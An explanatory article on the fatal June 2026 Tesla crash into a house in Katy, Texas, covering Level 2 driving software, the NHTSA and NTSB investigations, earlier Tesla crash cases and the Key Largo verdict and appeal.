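# The fatal Tesla crash into a house in Katy, Texas, and the federal investigation of it

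## Supervised driving software and the two federal safety agencies

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, near Houston, at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver, Michael David Butler, said the car had been driving itself. Tesla replied that he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and federal investigators later reported the same from the car's data. The dispute is therefore over how much of the blame, if any, belongs to the software he had switched on.

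That software was Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), which drives a route through ordinary traffic while a human watches.

### What Level 2 means

Engineers and regulators classify driving software on a scale from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The scale dates from 2014 and runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full automation), according to PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Level 0 features only warn the driver or help briefly, as automatic emergency braking does.

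The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, uses the same scale, and its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines the levels. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system can do both at once under some circumstances, but the human must stay fully and continuously engaged in the driving. A Level 3 system does all of the driving in some circumstances, but the human must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system needs no human on standby as long as it stays within its limits, such as certain roads or weather. A Level 5 system has no such limits.

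The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters for the Katy crash because that is where the job of driving passes from the human to the machine. Up to Level 2, you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", according to SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the preliminary report on the crash by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), states that Tesla itself classes FSD (Supervised) as Level 2.

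A level describes how driving is divided between the human and the software, and is a poor measure of the software's skill. Software that completes a hundred trips without help is still Level 2 if its maker relies on the driver to supervise it. The level also doesn't determine who is at fault after a crash. NHTSA treats Level 2 systems as motor vehicle equipment, which manufacturers must keep free of defects that pose an unreasonable risk. The agency adds in a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), that it uses crash data to evaluate whether manufacturers design adequately for foreseeable misuse. So a system may have a defect in the legal sense even when the driver is fully responsible for the driving and misuses the system.

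### Autopilot and FSD (Supervised)

Tesla has sold two Level 2 systems that people often confuse. Autopilot, the older one, combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which maintains a speed and following distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. FSD (Supervised) drives toward a destination. It stops at traffic lights and stop signs, handles intersections and roundabouts, makes turns, changes lanes without asking for confirmation, and enters and leaves highways. Neural networks in an onboard computer use input from cameras on all sides of the car to choose the path and speed. The speed depends on posted limits, surrounding traffic, data from other Teslas, and a profile the driver picks, from "Sloth", at or below the speed limit, up to "Mad Max".

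*Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's Model 3 owner's manual, describes Autopilot's cruise control and Autosteer as features for multi-lane roads with clear lane markings. It allows FSD (Supervised) on any type of road, including residential and city streets. This is the manual's English edition for Mexico, as of August 2026, and Tesla warns that features vary by market. By its description, the street in Katy, which had one lane in each direction and a 30 mph limit, was suitable for FSD (Supervised) but not for Autopilot.

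Plaintiffs in a lawsuit over an earlier Autopilot crash argued that Tesla should have made it impossible to switch the system on where it was not meant to be used, according to Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash*. That argument carries little weight here, because Tesla offers the system in this case for exactly this kind of street. Critics can still question whether the system performed well enough there and whether it kept its human supervisor attentive.

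### The end of the Autopilot name

The best-documented reason for the end of the Autopilot name is a ruling in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, had brought a case over Tesla's advertising since May 2021. Tesla had advertised a system designed for trips that required no action by the person in the driver's seat. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that on 16 December 2025 the department ruled both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading. An administrative law judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department softened this penalty and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot". Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of the newer system, Full Self-Driving.

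The next month, Ro (2026) reported in *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles* that buyers could no longer add Autopilot on Tesla's US order page, where only Traffic-Aware Cruise Control remained. On 17 February 2026, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using the term "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

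The ruling is probably only part of the explanation. It concerned a word in one state's advertising, but Tesla went further and dropped Autosteer itself from new cars, as InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* noted. A news report, *Tesla discontinues Autopilot in bid to boost adoption of its Full Self-Driving*, gives a commercial motive, and a buyer who wants a new car to steer itself now has a reason to pay for FSD (Supervised).

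The name "Autopilot" has outlived the product partly because Tesla used it until recently as the umbrella term for its driver-assistance features. Tesla's *About Autopilot*, from the Model 3 manual as it stood in December 2025, lists FSD (Supervised) as one of the Autopilot features. The newer manual groups them under "Self-Driving" instead, although Tesla's *About Self-Driving* states that none of them makes the car fully autonomous. Carscoops' *Tesla Avoids A Massive California Ban By Junking Its Most Famous Feature* notes that the old name also survives on Tesla's cars outside California, in other parts of the world. The car in Katy was a 2025 model, from before the change.

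The driver told police that he had the car in Full Self-Driving mode and told paramedics that it was on "Autopilot", according to court papers described in Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). The word "Autopilot" in a headline or witness statement is therefore poor evidence of which system was running. The NTSB identifies the system in this crash as FSD (Supervised).

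### What Tesla asks of the driver

The safety of a Level 2 system depends on the person supervising it. Supervising is dull, and people who oversee a mostly reliable machine tend to stop paying close attention, which researchers call automation complacency. Tesla tries to address this with a set of rules and a camera.

Under Tesla's manual, the driver must watch the road, put away handheld devices and be ready to take over at all times. A cabin camera checks for this whenever FSD (Supervised) is engaged, and the driver cannot turn the check off. The camera does not need a full view of the eyes, so it works through sunglasses. If the driver repeatedly looks away, a warning appears on the touchscreen and stays until the driver looks back at the road. If the camera cannot clearly see the driver's hands and arms, the touchscreen periodically displays a prompt to turn the steering wheel slightly.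 In an older edition of the manual, for Puerto Rico, Tesla warned drivers to keep their hands on the wheel as a general rule. The current text for FSD (Supervised) relies more on the camera, though part of the difference may be because the editions are for different markets.

A driver who ignores the prompts gets escalating warnings and then loses the system for the rest of the drive, which Tesla counts as a "strikeout". If the driver still does not steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its warning flashers and pulls over. After five strikeouts, Tesla suspends the driver from both Autosteer and FSD (Supervised) for a week. It removes a strikeout after three and a half days without another. Taking over voluntarily never counts against the driver.

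These measures suit a driver whose attention drifts over minutes. Tesla's manual gives no timings for the warnings, but a car at 70 mph covers about 100 feet every second, so escalating reminders can do little about a lapse that begins a few seconds before a crash.

Drivers can disengage FSD (Supervised) by braking, steering or pressing a button on the steering wheel. Tesla does not list pressing the accelerator as a way to disengage it, so the system can stay engaged while the driver controls the speed.

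### Two agencies with different powers

Both NHTSA and the NTSB are examining the Katy crash, and a reader of the news could easily take their work for one investigation.

NHTSA, part of the US Department of Transportation, enforces the law on vehicle safety. It can investigate suspected defects, compel companies to answer questions and see that manufacturers fix any defects. A manufacturer that learns of a safety defect must tell the agency, and owners get the repair free. *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall* explains that a manufacturer may start a recall itself or NHTSA may order one, so the agency does not need the company's consent.

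The NTSB is an independent agency that investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. It cannot order a recall. It lets interested organisations take part in an investigation as "parties", and the parties to the Katy investigation are the Harris County Sheriff's Office and Tesla. Its preliminary report of 15 July gives early facts, which the NTSB says may change, and does not give a probable cause.

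The NTSB therefore asks why this crash happened, and the cause may be the driver, the car, the road or a combination. When NHTSA looks for a defect, it asks whether a whole group of vehicles poses an unreasonable risk. Even if the NTSB attributed the crash to the driver alone, NHTSA could still find a defect in FSD (Supervised) based on other crashes. A recall would not prove that the defect contributed to the Katy crash.

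### How NHTSA investigates

NHTSA opened a special crash investigation, a detailed study of a single crash, in Katy on 22 June. The programme belongs to the agency's statistics centre and has run since 1972. Professional investigators collect hundreds of items on the vehicle, the occupants, the injuries, the road and the safety systems, for more than 100 crashes a year. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* describes the result as "an anecdotal data set", useful for the engineering study of unusual crashes. People and companies give the information voluntarily, according to a filing on the agency's crash studies (NHTSA, 2022), and the stated purpose is to develop safety measures.

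Opening a special investigation is therefore not a sign that NHTSA suspects a defect. Reuters counted nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that the agency believed involved driver assistance, with about two dozen reported deaths. The count shows sustained interest in the subject, but it doesn't measure how often such crashes happen, because NHTSA picks cases for what it can learn from them.

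Recalls come from a separate process, the defect investigation, which NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation runs in stages. Staff first screen complaints, manufacturers' data and earlier recalls, and no fixed number of reports triggers the next step. Most investigations then open as a preliminary evaluation. According to NHTSA's slides on the process, the agency sends the manufacturer a letter demanding information and evaluates the reply, and the stage ends with a recall, a closed case or an upgrade to an engineering analysis. In that analysis, the agency requests more information and does detailed technical work, after which it can press for a recall or close the case. The office also answers public petitions for an investigation, and it opens "recall queries" when it doubts that an earlier recall worked.

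According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, the agency aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18 months. A case that goes through both stages can take more than two years even when NHTSA meets these targets. Any software recall that follows may be quick, since the manufacturer can deliver the repair over the air.

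### The order that makes companies report crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has relied on its Standing General Order to learn of crashes it might investigate. The order requires car makers and other named companies to report certain crashes involving driving software. NHTSA issued the third amendment, the version now in force, on 24 April 2025. It took effect on 16 June 2025, and its reporting requirements last three years from the date of issue.

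For a Level 2 car, the company must report a crash on a publicly accessible road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash

- killed someone or sent someone to hospital,
- struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or
- set off an air bag.

A death counts whether or not the person killed was in the car, so the death of a woman in her own house counts. The company has five calendar days to report a crash after it has notice of it, which can come from media reports, lawsuits or unverified allegations. It must send an update the following month if it learns something materially new. Penalties for failing to report fully and truthfully reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

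The definition of "engaged" is deliberately broad. It covers a system that was on 20 seconds before impact but off at impact, and even a failed attempt to switch it on. NHTSA defended the 30-second window in its May 2026 notice, saying it allows for the time a handover between human and machine takes and for drivers' confusion about which of them is in control. The software therefore was or may have been involved in each crash in these records, but the entry alone does not show that it was steering or choosing the speed at impact.

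NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes other limits of the records. Some manufacturers learn of a crash almost at once because their cars transmit data, while others may hear of it only if the owner calls, so a company with better data may report more crashes without having more. Companies do not have to state how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel, so the records can't be used to calculate crash rates. Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the narrative of the crash, and whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, which may leave little in the public file about what happened.

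NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism and expects about 3,700 reports a year on Level 2 crashes. In the comments before the May 2026 notice, one respondent asked the agency to drop Level 2 systems from the order. NHTSA refused because reports on those systems had informed numerous investigations. The agency kept the order in its current form while planning to make it a permanent regulation.

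## Two earlier Tesla crashes with the accelerator pressed, 2019 and 2021

The crash reports that companies send to NHTSA rarely establish how the driver used the pedals, which was a central question in two earlier Tesla crashes. After a 2021 crash in Spring, Texas, the NTSB concluded that a drunk driver had sped up and lost control, and that Autopilot had no part in it. In a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, the driver had his foot on the accelerator while Autopilot steered, and a jury still assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility.

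### Spring, Texas, 2021

On 17 April 2021, a 2019 Model S ran off a street in Spring, a suburb of Houston, hit a tree and burned. Both men inside died. Responders found one in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. Local officials said they were "100% certain" that nobody had been in the driver's seat, and headlines then blamed Tesla's software, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *NTSB finds no evidence Autopilot was active in fatal Texas crash*.

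NTSB investigators took a similar car to the site to see whether the software could have worked there. In its preliminary findings that May, NTSB (2021) reported that they could engage the cruise control on that street. Autopilot as a whole was unavailable because the street had no lane lines.

The final report, in February 2023, also explained why the driver's seat was empty. The 59-year-old driver had been at the wheel, struck the front air bag hard enough to deform the steering wheel, and then apparently moved to the back, Fortune (2023) reported. Tesla's data showed the car accelerating from 39 to 67 mph about two seconds before the crash, according to Engadget's *NTSB*. The NTSB found no use of Autopilot at any time while the man owned the car, Shepardson and Jin reported for Reuters. His blood alcohol was 0.151 g/dL, nearly twice the legal limit. The NTSB's finding of probable cause,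 which Mezha printed in full, was excessive speed and failure to control the car, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines.

The officials were right that nobody was in the driver's seat when help arrived. But they wrongly inferred that nobody had been there at impact, and called this certain before anyone had examined the steering wheel or the data. The public waited 22 months for the full correction. In Katy, the first account came from the driver, who survived. He knew far more about the moments before his crash than any officer in Spring could have known about the one there, but he also had a personal stake in how people explained it.

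The finding on Autopilot in the Spring crash was unusually secure because both the road and the car's records supported it. Neither argument applies to the Katy crash, where the driver was using FSD (Supervised) on the kind of street Tesla offers it for. The harder question in Katy is how to divide responsibility when the software is on and the driver is also pressing the accelerator. A Florida court had already spent four years on that question.

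### Key Largo, Florida, 2019

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the undisputed facts of the 2019 crash. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road a few miles from his home in the Florida Keys. He had switched on Autopilot, whose cruise control held the car to 45 mph on roads of this kind. He pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, which overrode the 45 mph cap but left the car steering itself. Then he dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it.

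The car was approaching a T-intersection. It detected the stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. It gave no audible alert about any of them and never applied its emergency brakes, although its collision warning and automatic braking could both operate at up to 90 mph. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert, for no recorded reason. The car ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple standing near it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

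McGee never pressed the pedal beyond 20%, and both sides accepted that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. In Katy, the data showed the pedal pressed to 100%. The parties in Florida disagreed about what else McGee had switched off by pressing the pedal, particularly whether he had disabled the automatic emergency braking.

The driver immediately blamed himself, telling the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. He told police that he had been using "cruise control". He later acknowledged that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. The data supported his account, but the lawsuit was about whether the car should have been designed to account for such driver behavior.

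Tesla could arguably have expected this from McGee, who had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months of ownership, many of them less than ten minutes apart. At the time, a strikeout barely interrupted his use of Autopilot. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and turn it on again. On the trip that ended in the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, thought the changes Tesla made in a later Autopilot recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because Tesla would probably have suspended him from using the system by then.

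The two sides' accounts of the last warnings differ. According to the court's order, the car showed McGee a visual alert 66 seconds before the crash that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it, and gave no other alert until Autopilot shut off. Tesla later counted one audible and four visual warnings in the final 75 seconds. Tesla's slightly longer window may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

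### The crash data Tesla said it did not have

Much of what the jury knew about what the car detected came from a file that the plaintiffs spent years trying to get. The file, which Tesla calls a collision snapshot, records what the car's cameras detected before a crash. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui in the Washington Post, reconstructs the file's history from court records and interviews.

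Right after the crash, the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers, which confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla probably later took "affirmative action to delete" the copy on the central database too.

About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator brought two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never powered up the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Powering it up can launch software updates, which may overwrite stored data. Tesla withdrew the testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

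In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers got the computers back from the Highway Patrol and hired a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who was known for recovering data from wrecked Teslas. Tesla proposed turning on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected strongly, and the two sides eventually agreed that he could work on the data himself. That October he opened a forensic copy and within minutes found the data marked for deletion and a record that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later said in court that it had had the data on its servers all along.

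Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. The plaintiffs' lawyers thought the sequence of errors was too long to be accidental. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered it to repay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* later reported that in October 2025 she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over the same data. That would be a much harsher finding, and hard to reconcile with the earlier one unless she changed her view after the trial.

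Both sides then used the recovered data. In the video the hacker made from it, the car detects a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and plots a path straight through the parked Tahoe. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected people in front of it and done nothing. Smith told the jury that the data showed McGee had time to react if he had been watching. Both can be true, but at 62 mph a car covers 170 feet in under two seconds, so an alert at that point would have come very late for a man bent over the floor. Automatic braking, which needs no human reaction, had a better chance of at least slowing the car.

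In the Spring crash, too, the speed data came from Tesla, but the street and the bent steering wheel provided an independent check. Such checks may now be harder for outsiders. The hacker told the Post that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### Design and warnings

Angulo and the Benavides family sued McGee separately and settled with him. They brought four claims against Tesla. In June 2025 Judge Bloom dismissed two of them, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, and allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages, as Fortune (2025) reported. The jury then had to decide mainly whether the car's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn adequately of the car's dangers. For either claim, the plaintiffs also had to show that the defect or the inadequate warning helped cause the crash.

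In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and jurors readily cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. *Benavides v. Tesla* was the first such trial in which the victim was a third party, someone who had never bought the car or accepted its terms. Martha Avila was also a third party in the Katy crash.

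Florida courts use two tests to judge whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Jurors must apply the state of the art at the time of manufacture, which here was 2019. The plaintiffs argued that the car fell short in where it allowed Autopilot, how it monitored the driver and when it braked. Tesla (2025) answered each argument in a 71-page motion after the trial.

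The plaintiffs cited Tesla's own manual, which said Autosteer was intended only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that makers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla replied that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and that only one, the Cadillac CT6, restricted it by location, because Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The plaintiffs' experts also conceded that restricting Autosteer by location would not have stopped McGee from accelerating.

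The Model S monitored the driver by checking for hands on the wheel and had no camera to track the driver's eyes. Tesla said this was the prevailing practice and that only four cars used driver-facing cameras at the time. It also said, accurately, that McGee's hands had been on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. But this illustrates the plaintiffs' complaint, because a system that checks only for hands cannot detect that the driver is looking at the floor. Tesla's newer software monitors the driver through a cabin camera, so this part of the Florida case applies poorly to a 2025 car.

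Tesla's strongest technical argument concerned automatic braking. It said that in 2019 carmakers designed these systems to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. A system that also reacted to objects off the road would brake for hazards that weren't there and might cause crashes. Tesla said the detections in the video came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and had no control over the car. It had tested top-rated 2019 cars and found that none could have avoided this collision. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, had acknowledged that he never conclusively said the emergency braking should have triggered.

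Tesla also argued more simply that no ordinary consumer expects a car to stop while the driver is pressing the accelerator, an argument that came up again in Katy. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the system should have responded to the end of the road however McGee was driving, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*.

The dispute over warnings was mostly about what McGee believed. Tesla pointed to the manual on the touchscreen and to the message that appeared each time he engaged Autosteer. It also argued that nobody needs a warning against speeding through a stop sign while reaching for a phone. McGee admitted that he had never read the manual, and Tesla argued that under Florida precedent an inadequate warning cannot be the cause of a crash if the driver never read it. The plaintiffs said that the manual was hard to access and that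 public statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had undermined its warnings. McGee had not heard those statements, though he had probably watched online videos about the car's features.

The driver testified that he knew it was his job to notice stop signs and that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving. But he also thought that on Autopilot the car would stop rather than hit a parked vehicle. "I trusted the technology too much," he told the court, as quoted in Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025). This is automation complacency in a driver who knew the rules, and it suggests why the jury may have given the warnings less weight than Tesla did.

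### The verdict of August 2025

On 1 August 2025, after a three-week trial, the jury found Tesla liable. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, it found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm. The jurors rejected Tesla's argument that McGee was the sole cause, and assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. Tesla owes 33% of that, or $42.57 million, with $19.47 million going to the Benavides estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million, which most reports round to $243 million. Some headlines gave $329 million because they included McGee's share of the losses. Fortune (2025) reported that before the trial, Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million.

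The verdict is weaker evidence of any particular flaw than its size suggests. The jury heard several theories of what was wrong with the car and its warnings, and Tesla complained afterwards that nobody could tell which one the verdict was based on. Tesla also argued that the fight over the missing data had inflamed the jurors. Cummings gave this some support when she told the press she thought the jurors had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

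### The 2026 ruling and the appeal

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to enter judgment in its favour, order a new trial or cut the award, but she refused on 20 February 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

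The punitive damages seem the part of the judgment most vulnerable on appeal. Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and its supreme court has described the standard as a disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter". In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, because the system was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Tesla calls the two cases materially identical. Judge Bloom, who let the award stand, evidently did not think *Banner* ruled it out.

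Even if the plaintiffs are entitled to punitive damages, Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. The parties disagree about which compensatory damages count toward the cap. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, which puts the $200 million punitive award well within the limit. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues for counting only Tesla's share, which would lower the cap to $127.71 million. It cites a 2023 case in which the Florida Supreme Court compared a punitive award with the damages left after subtracting the plaintiff's share of fault. It also argues that the US Constitution may allow no more than a one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages when compensatory damages are substantial.

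The sums at stake, leaving aside interest and any cut to the compensatory damages, are as follows.

| Result on appeal | Punitive damages | Total against Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.57 million |
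| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 |

The Chamber filed its brief with three trade associations on 9 July 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed one for Tesla the same day, as did the Washington Legal Foundation (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). They all argue that large verdicts deter companies from introducing safety features, since a maker that offers no driver assistance cannot be sued for inadequate driver assistance. The argument has some force when applied to the braking claim, where Tesla says no 2019 car could have done better, but less when applied to the strikeouts, because Tesla already had a record of McGee's inattention and could have locked him out for longer without new technology.

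The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and no reported decision had followed by early December.

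## The crash in Katy and the opening of the federal investigation, 19 to 22 June 2026

The driver in Katy said the car had been driving itself, unlike the driver in Key Largo, who blamed himself within minutes. For most of the first three days, the Katy driver's statement was the only information the public had about what the software was doing.

### The street and the house

The crash happened on Friday 19 June, although some reports date it to 18 or 20 June. The NTSB put the time at about 8:03 p.m. On the night of the crash, the Harris County Precinct 5 Constable's Office, a local police force, had put it at about 8:30, according to ABC13's *Woman killed, driver injured after Tesla crashes through Katy-area home, HCSO says* (2026). The sky was clear, the road was dry and it was still light. The car was heading east, so the evening sun was behind it and probably did not dazzle the driver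 or the forward cameras.

Rose Hollow Lane, which has a 30 mph limit, ends at Blooming Park Lane, where eastbound drivers have to turn right. The Tesla continued straight, jumped the curb, crossed the lawn and part of a driveway, broke through the front wall of a two-storey brick house and came to rest inside.

At more than 70 mph, the car had over five times the energy it would have had at the speed limit. On dry asphalt, a car at 70 mph needs a curve with a radius of more than 300 feet, far wider than the corner of two residential streets. Once the car reached the intersection at that speed, neither the driver nor the software could have made the turn, so an explanation of the crash has to start with why it was going so fast.

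Martha Avila had lived in the house for 11 years with her daughter and son-in-law, Jennifer and Justin Barbour. She looked after their three children while both parents worked about 60 hours a week, the couple said in KPRC 2's *‘We just want answers’* (2026). The family was preparing dinner when the car came through the wall of the children's playroom at the front of the house, where Avila was. The children were not in the room. Justin Barbour had been cooking and had just stepped away to turn off his computer.

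FOX 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* reports that, according to the family's lawsuit, the wreckage pinned Avila. A helicopter took her to Memorial Hermann hospital, where she died. Most accounts give her age as 76, but one local story gives it as 71. An ambulance took the driver, who had been alone in the car, to hospital. Dispatch audio suggested that he had been stuck inside the car, but the NTSB later described his injuries as minor. The first reports mentioned nobody else going to hospital. The Barbours moved into hotels and planned to hold Avila's funeral in the Los Angeles area, where the family is from.

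### What the cameras recorded

The family gave reporters an 11-second doorbell video. The Tesla is visible for only about a second before it hits the house (Atkins, 2026, *Video appears to show Tesla speeding, jumping curb*). Another household nearby supplied footage of the car coming down the block. *Surveillance video shows Tesla flying through Katy neighborhood before slamming into home* (KPRC 2, 2026) covered similar street footage and noted on 22 June that the car's exact speed was still unclear.

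A neighbour, Bryan Diaz, told Atkins that he heard the car from "twenty houses down" and that it sped up as it came closer, from 60 to perhaps 80 mph. People judge speed poorly by ear, so his figures deserve little weight, even though the later data fell within that range. His impression that the car was accelerating is more useful, because other neighbours described hearing the same thing. If they were right, the car was not simply travelling at a steady speed when it failed to stop at the end of the street.

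In the second video, the car's side marker lights and taillights appear to flash as it approaches the house. The driver may have turned on the hazard lights. The software can also turn them on if a driver keeps ignoring its warnings, but it is then supposed to pull the car over. Or the lights may not have been flashing at all, since LED lamps often seem to flicker on video. Footage from inside the house shows the hazard lights flashing after the crash, but this is weaker evidence that they were on beforehand, because many cars switch them on automatically after a hard impact.

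The videos are good evidence of the car's path and high speed, but a camera on a house cannot record whether a driver's foot is on the accelerator or whether driving software is on.

### What officials saw and what the driver told them

The Harris County Sheriff's Office, which took charge of the investigation, reported in a statement that weekend that the car had left the road and gone through a brick wall "at a high rate of speed". Officers could check this part of the account against the damage at the scene. They also reported that the driver was cooperating and showed no signs of intoxication, according to Hemingway and Pereira (2026), in *Tesla allegedly in driver-assist mode crashes into house, woman killed*.

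The absence of visible signs of intoxication is weaker evidence than a blood test, which investigators used to establish the alcohol level in the Spring crash. Some coverage did not make this distinction. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026), said the police report noted that the driver "was not drunk".

The sheriff's office also said that the driver had failed to drive in a single lane. This is better read as a description of the car's path than as a finding that he, and not the software, was steering, since officers had no data yet on who or what was controlling it.

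The officers had only the driver's account of whether driving software was in use. The sheriff's office said he reported operating the car "with an automated driving assistance system engaged at the time of the crash", according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). On the first night, the constable's office had relayed his account more loosely, saying he had the Tesla "on autopilot". Neither office said it had confirmed this, and KPRC 2 reported on 23 June that investigators would need to extract data from the car to do so.

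Unlike the officials in Spring, the police in Katy attributed the claim to the person who made it and did not draw a conclusion about the cause. They had filed no charges by Monday 22 June.

The next day the sheriff's office said it had found no evidence of a mechanical malfunction, according to ABC13's *No evidence of mechanical malfunction found after Tesla crash that killed grandmother* (2026). That makes a broken part less likely, but the finding came only four days after the crash, and a search for mechanical faults does not test whether the software worked properly. The office said it was still trying to determine the cause.

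### How "the driver said" became "on Autopilot"

Headlines often left out the attribution to police. *A Tesla on Autopilot plowed into a Texas home* (Popa, 2026) reported in the body of the story that the driver had told police he was using Autopilot, but its headline and summary presented this unverified claim as fact.

An Indian newspaper, the Free Press Journal, went further with the headline *CCTV Footage Shows Tesla On Autopilot Crashing Into Texas Home*. An outside camera could not have recorded whether Autopilot was on. This is arguably the worse of the two mistakes, because it presents the video as independent proof when no such proof existed.

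ABC's story had a more cautious headline from the start. 6abc first ran it as *Tesla allegedly in autopilot mode crashes into house, woman killed*. A later version replaced "autopilot" with "driver-assist", and an editor's note said the story had been "updated for clarity". This corrected the name of the system, but both versions still reported the sheriff's office as stating that the driver "was operating" the car with a driving assistance system. The fuller quotation in the Reuters story shows that the office had said only that the driver reported this.

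The driver turned out to be right that a system was on, but the headlines were still misleading. They named the wrong product and, more seriously, most readers would take "on Autopilot" to mean that the software was doing the driving, including choosing the speed. Nobody outside Tesla had evidence of that in the first three days, and the data later suggested otherwise.

Some of the background in the early coverage was also a poor match for this crash. KPRC 2 cited NHTSA's 2024 analysis of nearly a thousand crashes involving Autopilot. In more than half of the crashes analysed, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 82% the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Automation complacency would be expected to produce such late or missing reactions, but the figures are little help in understanding a crash in which the driver may have been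 pressing the accelerator.

### What NHTSA opened on 22 June

After the Wall Street Journal reported that NHTSA had opened a special crash investigation, the agency confirmed it in an emailed statement on Monday 22 June but gave no further details, according to Claims Journal's *Deadly Tesla Crash Spurs Investigation by US Auto Safety Agency* (2026). The Associated Press called the investigation significant because Elon Musk considers the technology behind Tesla's expanding robotaxi service key to the company's future.

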